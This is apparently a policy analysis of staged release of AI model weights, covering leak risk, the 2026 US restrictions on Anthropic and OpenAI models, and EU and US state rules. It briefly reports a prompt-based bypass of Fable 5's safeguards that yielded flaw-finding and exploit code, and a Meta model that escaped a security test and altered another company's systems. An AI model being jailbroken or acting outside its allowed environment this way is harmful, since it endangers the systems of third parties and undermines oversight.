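The researchers' risks of leaking the weights may not be independent. If they all keep their copies on the same cloud service, one security flaw could expose every copy at once, but most of the time no copy would leak. If each researcher's risk stays the same, this clustering makes it less likely that any copy leaks. The developer may also have misjudged the risk for the whole group. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% for everyone or 0.9% for everyone, the chance of at least one leak falls from 63% to about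 51%. Neither correction makes it safe to send weights to hundreds of people, and 0.5% may be too low for a model that many people badly want.

Hosted access avoids this risk because users never receive the weights. A developer with 20,000 hosted users has no more copies to guard than one with 200. A statute could therefore make hosted access the default for researchers and reserve copies of the weights for the few whose work requires them. Hosted access can include controlled environments that let researchers examine a model's internals.

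### What a law could do after a leak

If a model's weights leak, a regulator should be able to lift the waiting period once it has confirmed that the leaked files are genuine. Defenders and ordinary researchers could then use the model as freely as criminals, which would avoid the situation Meserole criticised. This would be better than ending the duty as soon as the weights are public, because a developer that wanted to publish early would then have less reason to guard its weights, and might even leak them deliberately. The regulator should still investigate the leak and punish any negligence, and the duty should continue for versions that have not leaked.

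The same rule could cover independent copies, but someone would have to decide whether a copy was close enough to the original. The Brown students compared how well the two models predicted text, which is a poor measure of how useful each would be to a criminal. A regulator should instead compare the dangerous abilities that justified the stage. If the public copy matches the original in those abilities, keeping the original restricted adds little protection, and its developer has done nothing that deserves a penalty.

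A law could also bind the companies that host or use leaked weights. Websites already have to decide whether to remove files in copyright and contract disputes. When Hugging Face was asked to take down weights published by Runway, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, it did not know what Runway and Stability AI had agreed. In its *Legal issue(s)* discussion, Hugging Face marked the files as disputed, waited for a formal legal request and reserved the right to disable them. A law could spare hosts this guesswork by letting a regulator issue removal notices, with a quick appeal for uploaders who had permission.

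Removal notices wouldn't reach copies on file-sharing networks, where LLaMA spread. A ban on commercial use would restrain established businesses, which have property to lose, much more than anonymous criminals. Together, the measures could still make a leaked model harder to find and keep it out of easy-to-use apps. That would hinder people with little technical skill, though probably not a capable criminal group.

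The third option is to penalise poor security, which is easier to justify when a developer could have prevented the leak. EU law already requires developers of the most capable models to protect them. For a staged release, a regulator could ask how many people received the weights, whether hosted access would have served them as well, and whether the developer could trace each copy. A developer that met a clear standard should not pay the same fine as one that sent its weights to hundreds of people it did not know. If every leak brought a heavy fine regardless of fault, developers would probably stop sharing weights with researchers.

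Recipients could share the liability, as they did under OpenAI's agreement for GPT-2. Unlimited liability might make them careful, but it might also drive away universities that cannot accept the financial risk. It also works only if the developer can identify who leaked the model.

### Whether leaks make staging pointless

Gokaslan and Cohen's argument against withholding GPT-2 is strongest for a model that outsiders can cheaply reproduce. Once a comparable model is public, withholding the original denies its benefits to honest users and hardly slows anyone else. Leaks are a separate reason to doubt staged release. Stable Diffusion and LLaMA each leaked within two weeks, before researchers could have finished much work.

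But a stage that ends early can still be useful. Suppose the stage in the example with 200 researchers was due to last 90 days, with the same risk of a leak every day. Despite the 63% chance of a leak, the weights would stay private for about 57 days on average. OpenAI argued that even its imperfect delay had given researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to become more sceptical of what it read, though it did not measure either effect. The value of a short delay depends on what people do with it. Meta had set no particular work for the week before LLaMA leaked, so that week was of little use.

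The two leaks are also poor evidence against hosted stages, because in both cases the developer had already sent weights to outsiders. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview only through hosted access, and nobody has publicly confirmed a leak of its weights. A staging law should therefore require developers to finish the most urgent defensive work in a hosted stage with few users before they send the weights to anyone outside.

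## What happened when the US government imposed staged access in 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two leading AI models, one just after its release and the other just before. With no law on staged release to apply, it sent Anthropic an export-control letter and made an informal request to OpenAI. Both actions came within four weeks of an executive order that had described early government access as voluntary.

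| | Executive order | Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Request about GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | Signed 2 June | 12 June to 1 July | 26 June to 9 July |
| Who drew the boundary | The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count; developers decide whether to take part | The Commerce Secretary | Two White House offices, with the government approving customers |
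| Stated evidence | Classified tests of hacking ability | None in the letter; officials later cited their own risk evaluation | Ability similar to that of Anthropic's Mythos, according to an unnamed source |
| What would end the restriction | The passing of 30 days at most | Nothing specified: "until further notice" | Nothing specified |
| Right of challenge | None, but a developer could decline | A licence application or a lawsuit | None, because no formal order existed |

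### The June order

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. He gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide, after consulting other officials, which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model counted, and could give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

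News reports usually describe the 30 days of government access as the 30 days before public release. Under the order, they come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order therefore describes release in three steps, first to the government, then to selected partners, and then to everyone else. The first step is a delay with a maximum length but no minimum. Trump set no length for the second step and named no test result that would stop a model from moving on to the third.

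An earlier draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, attributes the cut to 30 days to industry leaders who argued that a longer review would slow American developers relative to China. Trump did not explain in the order why 30 days would be enough to test a model.

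The order's provisions for helping defenders during a restricted stage are more promising. Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. He also told the cybersecurity agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic's Glasswing programme had been weak in both areas. Agencies had 30 days to carry out these instructions, so they had probably not finished when Commerce acted against Anthropic.

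A developer that disagrees with the NSA's designation has no right to contest it, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. The developer can protect itself by declining to take part. Trump also wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or preclearance. That limit applies only to that section. Elsewhere, the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

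### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: 19 days offline

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm that Friday, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Lutnick demanded that Anthropic obtain a licence before supplying either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The rule also applied inside the United States to foreigners without permanent residence, including some of Anthropic's staff.

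Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Lutnick seems to have intended this. According to a reporter's post collected by Backlist, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the company could not keep the model available under such a rule, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." Although the rule was written to separate Americans from foreigners, it returned two released models to the stage at which only the developer's staff can use them.

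The directive also cut off the people staged release is meant to help. The government was concerned about a weakness in the safeguards of Fable 5, the public version, but the approved defenders in Glasswing also lost access to Mythos 5. A staging law should let a regulator suspend public access without ending vetted access, unless the vetted users are the problem.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Commerce had regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Harvard article considers the directive's legal basis novel and uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national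 in the world.

#### The evidence

Lutnick gave Anthropic no reason in the letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had used prompts to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was and what happened before the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the bypass could help someone get a cyber weapon working, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic described the bypass as a narrow trick that had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details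 and had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, the bypass added no risk. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but it named the models so that others could check. A regulator should have made the same comparison before acting.

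The government gave much less detail. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he referred them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both Fable 5's original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two statements do not quite contradict each other, since strong safeguards can still have a gap, but they leave it unclear what the evaluation found to justify withdrawing the model.

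Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision, because this kind of letter does not require it. The order of 2 June had given the NSA, CISA, the Treasury and several White House offices a part in designing the review of frontier models, but Commerce was able to impose a much stricter limit on its own.

#### How the restriction ended

Access returned in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that the permission covered organisations on an attached list, as well as the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. In effect, the government had run its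 own staged release, with a five-day vetted stage.

Since 12 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless programming requests. According to Cyber Security News (2026), it had also committed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models, and Lutnick's letter of 30 June relied on those commitments.

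Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the directive, points out in *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty* that the exact terms of those commitments remain secret. Commerce also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke the commitments or "should circumstances change". Another developer therefore could not tell from this case whether a better classifier would have been enough. Commerce had used a suspected flaw in one model to gain a say in the release of later models, about which it had no evidence yet. A statute with a clear evidence gate would prevent that kind of bargain, because a developer that produced the evidence would have no further obligations.

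#### Who could challenge it

Anthropic complied and negotiated. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set by statute. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal judge in Washington on 23 June to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never decided whether the directive was lawful. Courts rarely settle a novel question in 19 days, so a government that keeps its restrictions short may never have to defend one. That is a good reason for a staging law to provide an appeal that is decided within days.

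Congress had no more success at the time. On 18 June four members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked what evidence Commerce had, whether public open-weight models had the same ability, what criteria would end the restriction and who would decide. A well-drafted staging statute would settle most of those questions before any regulator acted.

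The lack of criteria also added to suspicions that politics played a part. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the directive. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The government's intervention over GPT-5.6 soon afterwards weakens the charge that it singled out Anthropic, although it treated OpenAI far more gently. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot check whether the two models deserved different treatment.

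### GPT-5.6: approval customer by customer

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, made the request to OpenAI. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said the request was made because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that the administration wanted to be sure of the safeguards on any model that strong.

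*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". On 26 June, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). All of them used it through OpenAI's own services.

*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports OpenAI's test results for Sol, the strongest of the three versions. Sol found bugs in the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not put together a complete attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of the most serious level of cyber risk in its own safety policy. On one test of exploiting flaws, however, Sol did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview while producing a third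 as much text. Sol would therefore have passed a gate set at OpenAI's own threshold, but not one set by comparison with a model already under restriction. If Axios' source is right, the government used a comparison of that kind.

A comparison with a reference model is easy to write into a law, but it becomes outdated. A model that was exceptional in April may be ordinary by December, when holding back equally capable models would protect nobody. A regulator would have to update the reference often or use marginal risk instead.

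Nobody said in public what would end the preview. Altman hoped it would last a couple of weeks. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed this in the same article, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July, saying "No such permission is required or granted". Yet Lutnick had just posted that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

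These two versions have different consequences for anyone who wanted to object. If OpenAI was free to launch when it liked, it had no government decision to appeal. A company left out of the preview had none either, because OpenAI formally chose the customers, whatever the government had said about each company.

OpenAI was probably less free to refuse the government's request than the White House official suggested. It had begun working with the administration on the release before the directive against Anthropic, so fear of similar treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. But the government had forced a competitor's models offline less than two weeks before the request. Kessler made the connection openly in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June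 order. The R Street Institute argues that the directive was the compulsory preclearance that Trump had disclaimed. That is a fair description of its effect, and the threat of another directive may be just as effective at making later developers seek clearance.

OpenAI started with a limited preview at the government's request and used the time to test whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. But it objected to the arrangement as a long-term approach, because it kept the best tools from defenders and ordinary customers.

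### The August framework and its exemption for open weights

On 4 August officials showed AI companies the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, and that neither condition is clearly defined. During the 30 days of government access, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees may use it, and the developer logs everyone who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final product. Test results from a near-final model are more likely to hold for the released one, but testing that late leaves the developer less time to correct what the government finds.

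Open-weight models are exempt. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) describes an exemption for open models made by US companies, while Axios describes one for open models in general. The government has not published the text that would settle the difference. Axios also reports that the framework cannot be interpreted as restricting open models after their release.

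*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) opposes the exemption but sets out the main arguments for it. The chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association had campaigned for open models, arguing that start-ups can adapt them cheaply and compete with larger firms. Others argue that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them, sometimes within minutes. They also say that banning a model that failed the review would stop law-abiding American companies from using it, while criminals abroad would still download it.

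MacCarthy replies that publishing the weights is a business decision and doesn't make a model safer. His example is Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, which would put it outside the framework. Ramkumar's sources thought Meta's closed models might also go unreviewed, because they may not be strong enough. MacCarthy adds that American websites and cloud companies would obey a ban, which would make a dangerous model much harder for ordinary users to find. He also thinks the exemption gives away a bargaining advantage with China, whose developers want access to the US market.

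Safeguards can be removed from an open model, but that is a reason to test the model without them, and the NSA's tests are supposed to measure ability anyway. The argument that bans are futile applies to weights that are already public. It is a weak argument against reviewing an American model before publication, when only the developer has copies. MacCarthy overstates his case when he says that closed models can also lose their safeguards, for example through fine-tuning, because a provider can monitor a customised model on its own servers and withdraw it.

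The framework applies only to models at the state of the art, so weaker models don't need the exemption. The exemption's only effect is to spare open-weight models that reach that level, the one case in which a release would be both dangerous and impossible to reverse. The government still reviews closed models, which it could switch off later.

Officials seem to have recognized the difficulty. At the same meeting, they told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. A week later, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned that excluding open-weight models would become harder to defend if they approached closed ones in cybersecurity.

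Outsiders cannot tell whether the exemption still stands, because the government has kept the framework secret. The June order did not require officials to publish it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on the day of the meeting that officials would share the details only with participating companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found smaller AI companies unhappy about this. The text was still unpublished around September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

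Some of this secrecy makes sense. If the government published its test questions, developers could train their models to do well on them, and attackers might learn what worries it most. But it could publish the definition of a covered model, the list of exemptions and the procedure without revealing the questions. Private briefings can be enough for a voluntary scheme with three or four large companies, but under a legal duty, a small developer that wasn't briefed would have no way of knowing that it was breaking the law.

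### What interventions on hosted models leave untested

Commerce sent its letter three days after Fable 5's release, and Anthropic shut the model down within hours. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the letter would have come too late, because people could already have downloaded them. A government needs to know what a model can do to step in before publication, as the US government did with GPT-5.6. The August framework exempts developers of open-weight models from the review that would provide this information.

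The two interventions also give little idea of what evidence should allow publishing a model's weights. In both cases the government wanted assurance about safeguards on the developer's servers, which would not protect a downloaded copy. Under the standard Commerce applied to Fable 5, a single narrow bypass was enough for the model to be withdrawn. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to all leading developers would halt almost all their new releases. No capable open-weight model could meet it, because users can remove the refusals altogether.

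Anthropic closed a specific gap in its safeguards in about two weeks, and CAISI completed further tests of GPT-5.6 in a similar time. This suggests that a legally required stage for government testing could produce useful results even if it lasted only weeks. It is much weaker evidence of how long defenders need to repair vulnerable software, because the government did not make those repairs a condition for ending either restriction.

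The events of 2026 also did not test how a staging duty would work against a developer determined to resist. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell access to hosted models, so they lose revenue every day a model is offline, and they depend on good relations with the US government. A company that gives its weights away has less to lose from a suspension and can irreversibly release a model within hours.

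## What laws in force in Europe and the US states require

No AI safety law in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois requires developers to release models in stages. EU law comes closest, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks, and an official code of practice lists staged access as one way to do so. The state laws mostly require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it.

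### What is binding in the EU

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. The current threshold is 10^25 calculations during training, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. These duties also apply to open-weight models above the threshold. But the article does not require developers to release models in stages or wait before release, and they do not need permission to publish weights.

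A voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, sets out the details. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces the final text of July 2025. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), accepts the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance and offers signatories less paperwork. CSET calls this a "presumption of conformity", which slightly overstates the Code's legal effect, because under its terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Developers that do not sign must meet Article 55 in some other way.

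| Provision | Legal status | Effect on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Binding | The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks but can choose how |
| Measures 4.1 and 4.2 | One accepted way to comply | The developer sets its own limits and may release only a model that stays within them |
| Measure 5.1 | One accepted way to comply | Safeguards must suit the way the developer releases the model |
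| Staged access, listed in Measure 5.1 | Example only | The developer may withhold the weights at first |
| Commitment 6 | One accepted way to comply | The developer must secure the weights until it publishes them |
| Commitment 7 | One accepted way to comply | The developer must report to the regulator but does not need its approval |

The Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. Meta, Moonshot and Thinking Machines, which have all published model weights, are not on the list. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. For these three companies, the Code is only a guide to what the regulator may expect.

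### A gate that the developer designs

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory divides each major risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's present abilities. The signatory explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that missed some of what the model can do, and safeguards that users get around or switch off.

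A developer might, for example, define its top tier for hacking as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. To leave a margin, it could treat a model as having reached that tier once it completes 80% of the steps in a test.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may release a model only if it has assessed the risks and judged them acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. This could keep a model's weights private indefinitely, but the signatory itself chooses the threshold for acceptable risk, arranges the tests and decides whether the model has passed.

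Measure 1.3 lets a signatory update its safety plan, including its criteria, if it records what it changed and why. It has to send the new version to the regulator but does not need approval. CSET's argument that developers cannot easily relax their criteria just before a release, because they have to set them in advance, is therefore only partly true. The public may never see the change, because signatories have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

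### Staged access as one of eight examples

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that can withstand attacks such as harmful fine-tuning and that take account of how the developer will distribute the model. Staged access is one of its eight examples. A developer could limit its API to vetted users, widen access as it learns from monitoring, or begin by "not making the model parameters publicly available for download". A signatory can choose other safeguards instead of staging a release.

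Fewer of the listed measures work for a dangerous open-weight model, because filters and refusal training offer little protection once the weights are public. Removing dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, may have a more lasting effect. If that does not reduce the risk enough, the developer can comply with Measure 4.2 only by withholding the weights. The Code can therefore make staging compulsory in practice, but only for a developer that has concluded its own model is too dangerous to publish.

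### The duty to secure unpublished weights

Under Commitment 6, signatories must protect their models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release, including by their own staff. The duty ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

The exemption is based on marginal risk, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than an open-weight model anyone can download. But the drafters did not specify which capabilities to compare. A model could be worse than the best open-weight model at most tasks but better at hacking, which would make its theft dangerous. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, should apply the exemption only to models that are inferior in every dangerous capability.

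The exemption also expands whenever someone publishes a stronger model, because every weaker closed model then falls outside the commitment. The wording does not exclude leaked weights, so if thieves posted a leading model online, developers of weaker models could argue that they no longer had to secure their own. They would still have to assess the risks of those models and report on them.

### One open-weight model under the Code

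Suppose the developer of Larch, the imaginary flaw-finding model from earlier, has signed the Code and wants to publish the weights on 1 March.

The developer first notifies the Commission that it is building a model above the threshold. The developer must complete its safety plan at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. This is the closest the Code comes to a fixed delay, but a developer that already has a plan from an earlier model may not have to wait at all.

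In January the developer tests Larch with and without its safeguards. It judges filtered API access acceptable but not publication, because defenders have yet to repair many of the flaws Larch can find. Under Commitment 7, it gives the AI Office a Model Report by the day it opens the API, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, what would undermine that conclusion and how it made its decision. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The developer can open the API without waiting for a reply.

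By late February the developer wants to publish the weights. Its case for releasing Larch relied on filters that will no longer apply, so it has to update the report. The Code is unclear about whether it must do so before publishing. Signatories must complete a full assessment before "placing" a model on the market, which in EU law means supplying it for the first time. The developer already did that with Larch in January. An update must also come first if the developer deliberately changes the model, but publishing the weights changes who can use and alter the model, not the model itself. In other cases, a signatory has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish its update.

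A careful developer would complete the new assessment before publishing, and Measure 4.2 still forbids publication if the developer judges the risk unacceptable. But to remove the doubt, the drafters should have required a separate assessment before any publication of weights.

The developer decides that defenders have fixed enough flaws and publishes Larch's weights on 1 March. It can send the AI Office the updated report up to five business days after completing it. No official has chosen any of the stages. The AI Office could have intervened in January or February, but by the time it reads the new report, people may have been downloading Larch for a week.

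### The AI Office's first four months with full powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office can evaluate models before release.

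The AI Office could probably use these powers to require staged release of a particular model. If it thought Larch too dangerous to publish, it could require the developer to keep the weights private until the developer had reduced the risk. The Office would know that Larch existed, because developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model. But it would have to act on its own initiative, before the developer published the weights.

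The AI Office has moved cautiously so far. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's first choice, with formal powers available if those are not enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and followed a series of security incidents at leading AI companies.

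On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and how they had changed their safety practices (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

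Requests for information are the only formal power the AI Office is publicly known to have used. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Larch's developer likewise relied on its own declarations for each decision. The AI Office cannot enforce a stage boundary unless it can independently check whether the model was ready for the next stage.

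The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Enforcement of Article 55 still began on schedule. Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the people shown. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the rules for general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

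### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and most duties fall on "large" developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they identify catastrophic risks and how they review their safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

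The law defines "deploy" so broadly that it barely distinguishes one stage of release from another. A developer deploys a model by making it available for others to use, modify or copy, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Opening an API and publishing weights both count. The developer must publish a report, including a summary of its risk assessments, by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. If Larch's developer reports when it opens the API in January, it probably doesn't need to report again when it publishes the model in March, because the model is the same.

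However, SB 53 can make a voluntary promise binding. Suppose a large developer's framework says it will give network defenders 90 days with any model as capable as Larch before publishing the weights. If the developer publishes them after 30 days, California's Attorney General can sue it for breaking its own rule, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

A company can fairly easily avoid being held to a promise of staged release under SB 53. It can change its framework first and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it could drop the promise, publish the weights the next day and justify the change weeks later. It could also make no promise at all. SB 53 may discourage developers from committing to stages, since a company that keeps its plans vague has fewer commitments to breach.

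California's maximum penalty is also small. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the EU maximum would be $300 million, 300 times California's. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, and a start-up that trains a frontier model and gives away the weights may earn far less than the $500 million threshold, however dangerous its model is. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future, but left those risks to later legislation.

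California and the EU also treat existing models differently when they judge risk. Under SB 53, a developer can disregard the danger of information its model provides only if people can already get it in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". It cannot excuse dangerous advice from its own model by showing that a competitor's open-weight model gives the same advice. The EU's security exemption depends on that kind of comparison. California's rule prevents developers from using each release to justify the next, but it could also lead a developer to treat a model as dangerous when it adds nothing to what people can already download.

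Signatories of the EU Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. In California, by contrast, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a leak like LLaMA's would probably not qualify. A staging law would need the EU's approach, because a regulator cannot decide whether to lift a restriction if it does not know that the weights have leaked.

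### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that New York's law will apply to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million.

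Illinois's law is similar but also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, described it in July 2026 as the first state law to do so. An auditor could discover that a company had ignored its own release policy, but a yearly audit might come months after the company had published the weights. An audit could hold weights back only if the law required it before publication.

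None of the three laws requires a developer to wait for a regulator's approval before publishing weights. California's SB 1047 would have gone further by forbidding developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, objecting that it set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering where people would use the model. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 but dropped it in a deal with the governor.

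A draft of California's SB 53 would have required developers to undergo annual audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the final law does not require them. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, neither of which requires developers to have an audit before release. SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out certain audits. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), Connecticut and Virginia already have similar schemes. OpenAI supported the two California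 laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, feared that California would create a separate system while national and international standards were still developing. A future staged-release law could use these auditors to check whether a model had met the conditions for publication.

### Changes won by open-source developers

Open-source developers have persuaded California's legislators to narrow several duties that assumed a company could control its software after release. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a 2025 law that required providers of operating systems to ask for users' ages and pass an age range to apps. Volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, some of which have no central user accounts. A later bill, AB 1856, excluded anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took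 a similar approach.

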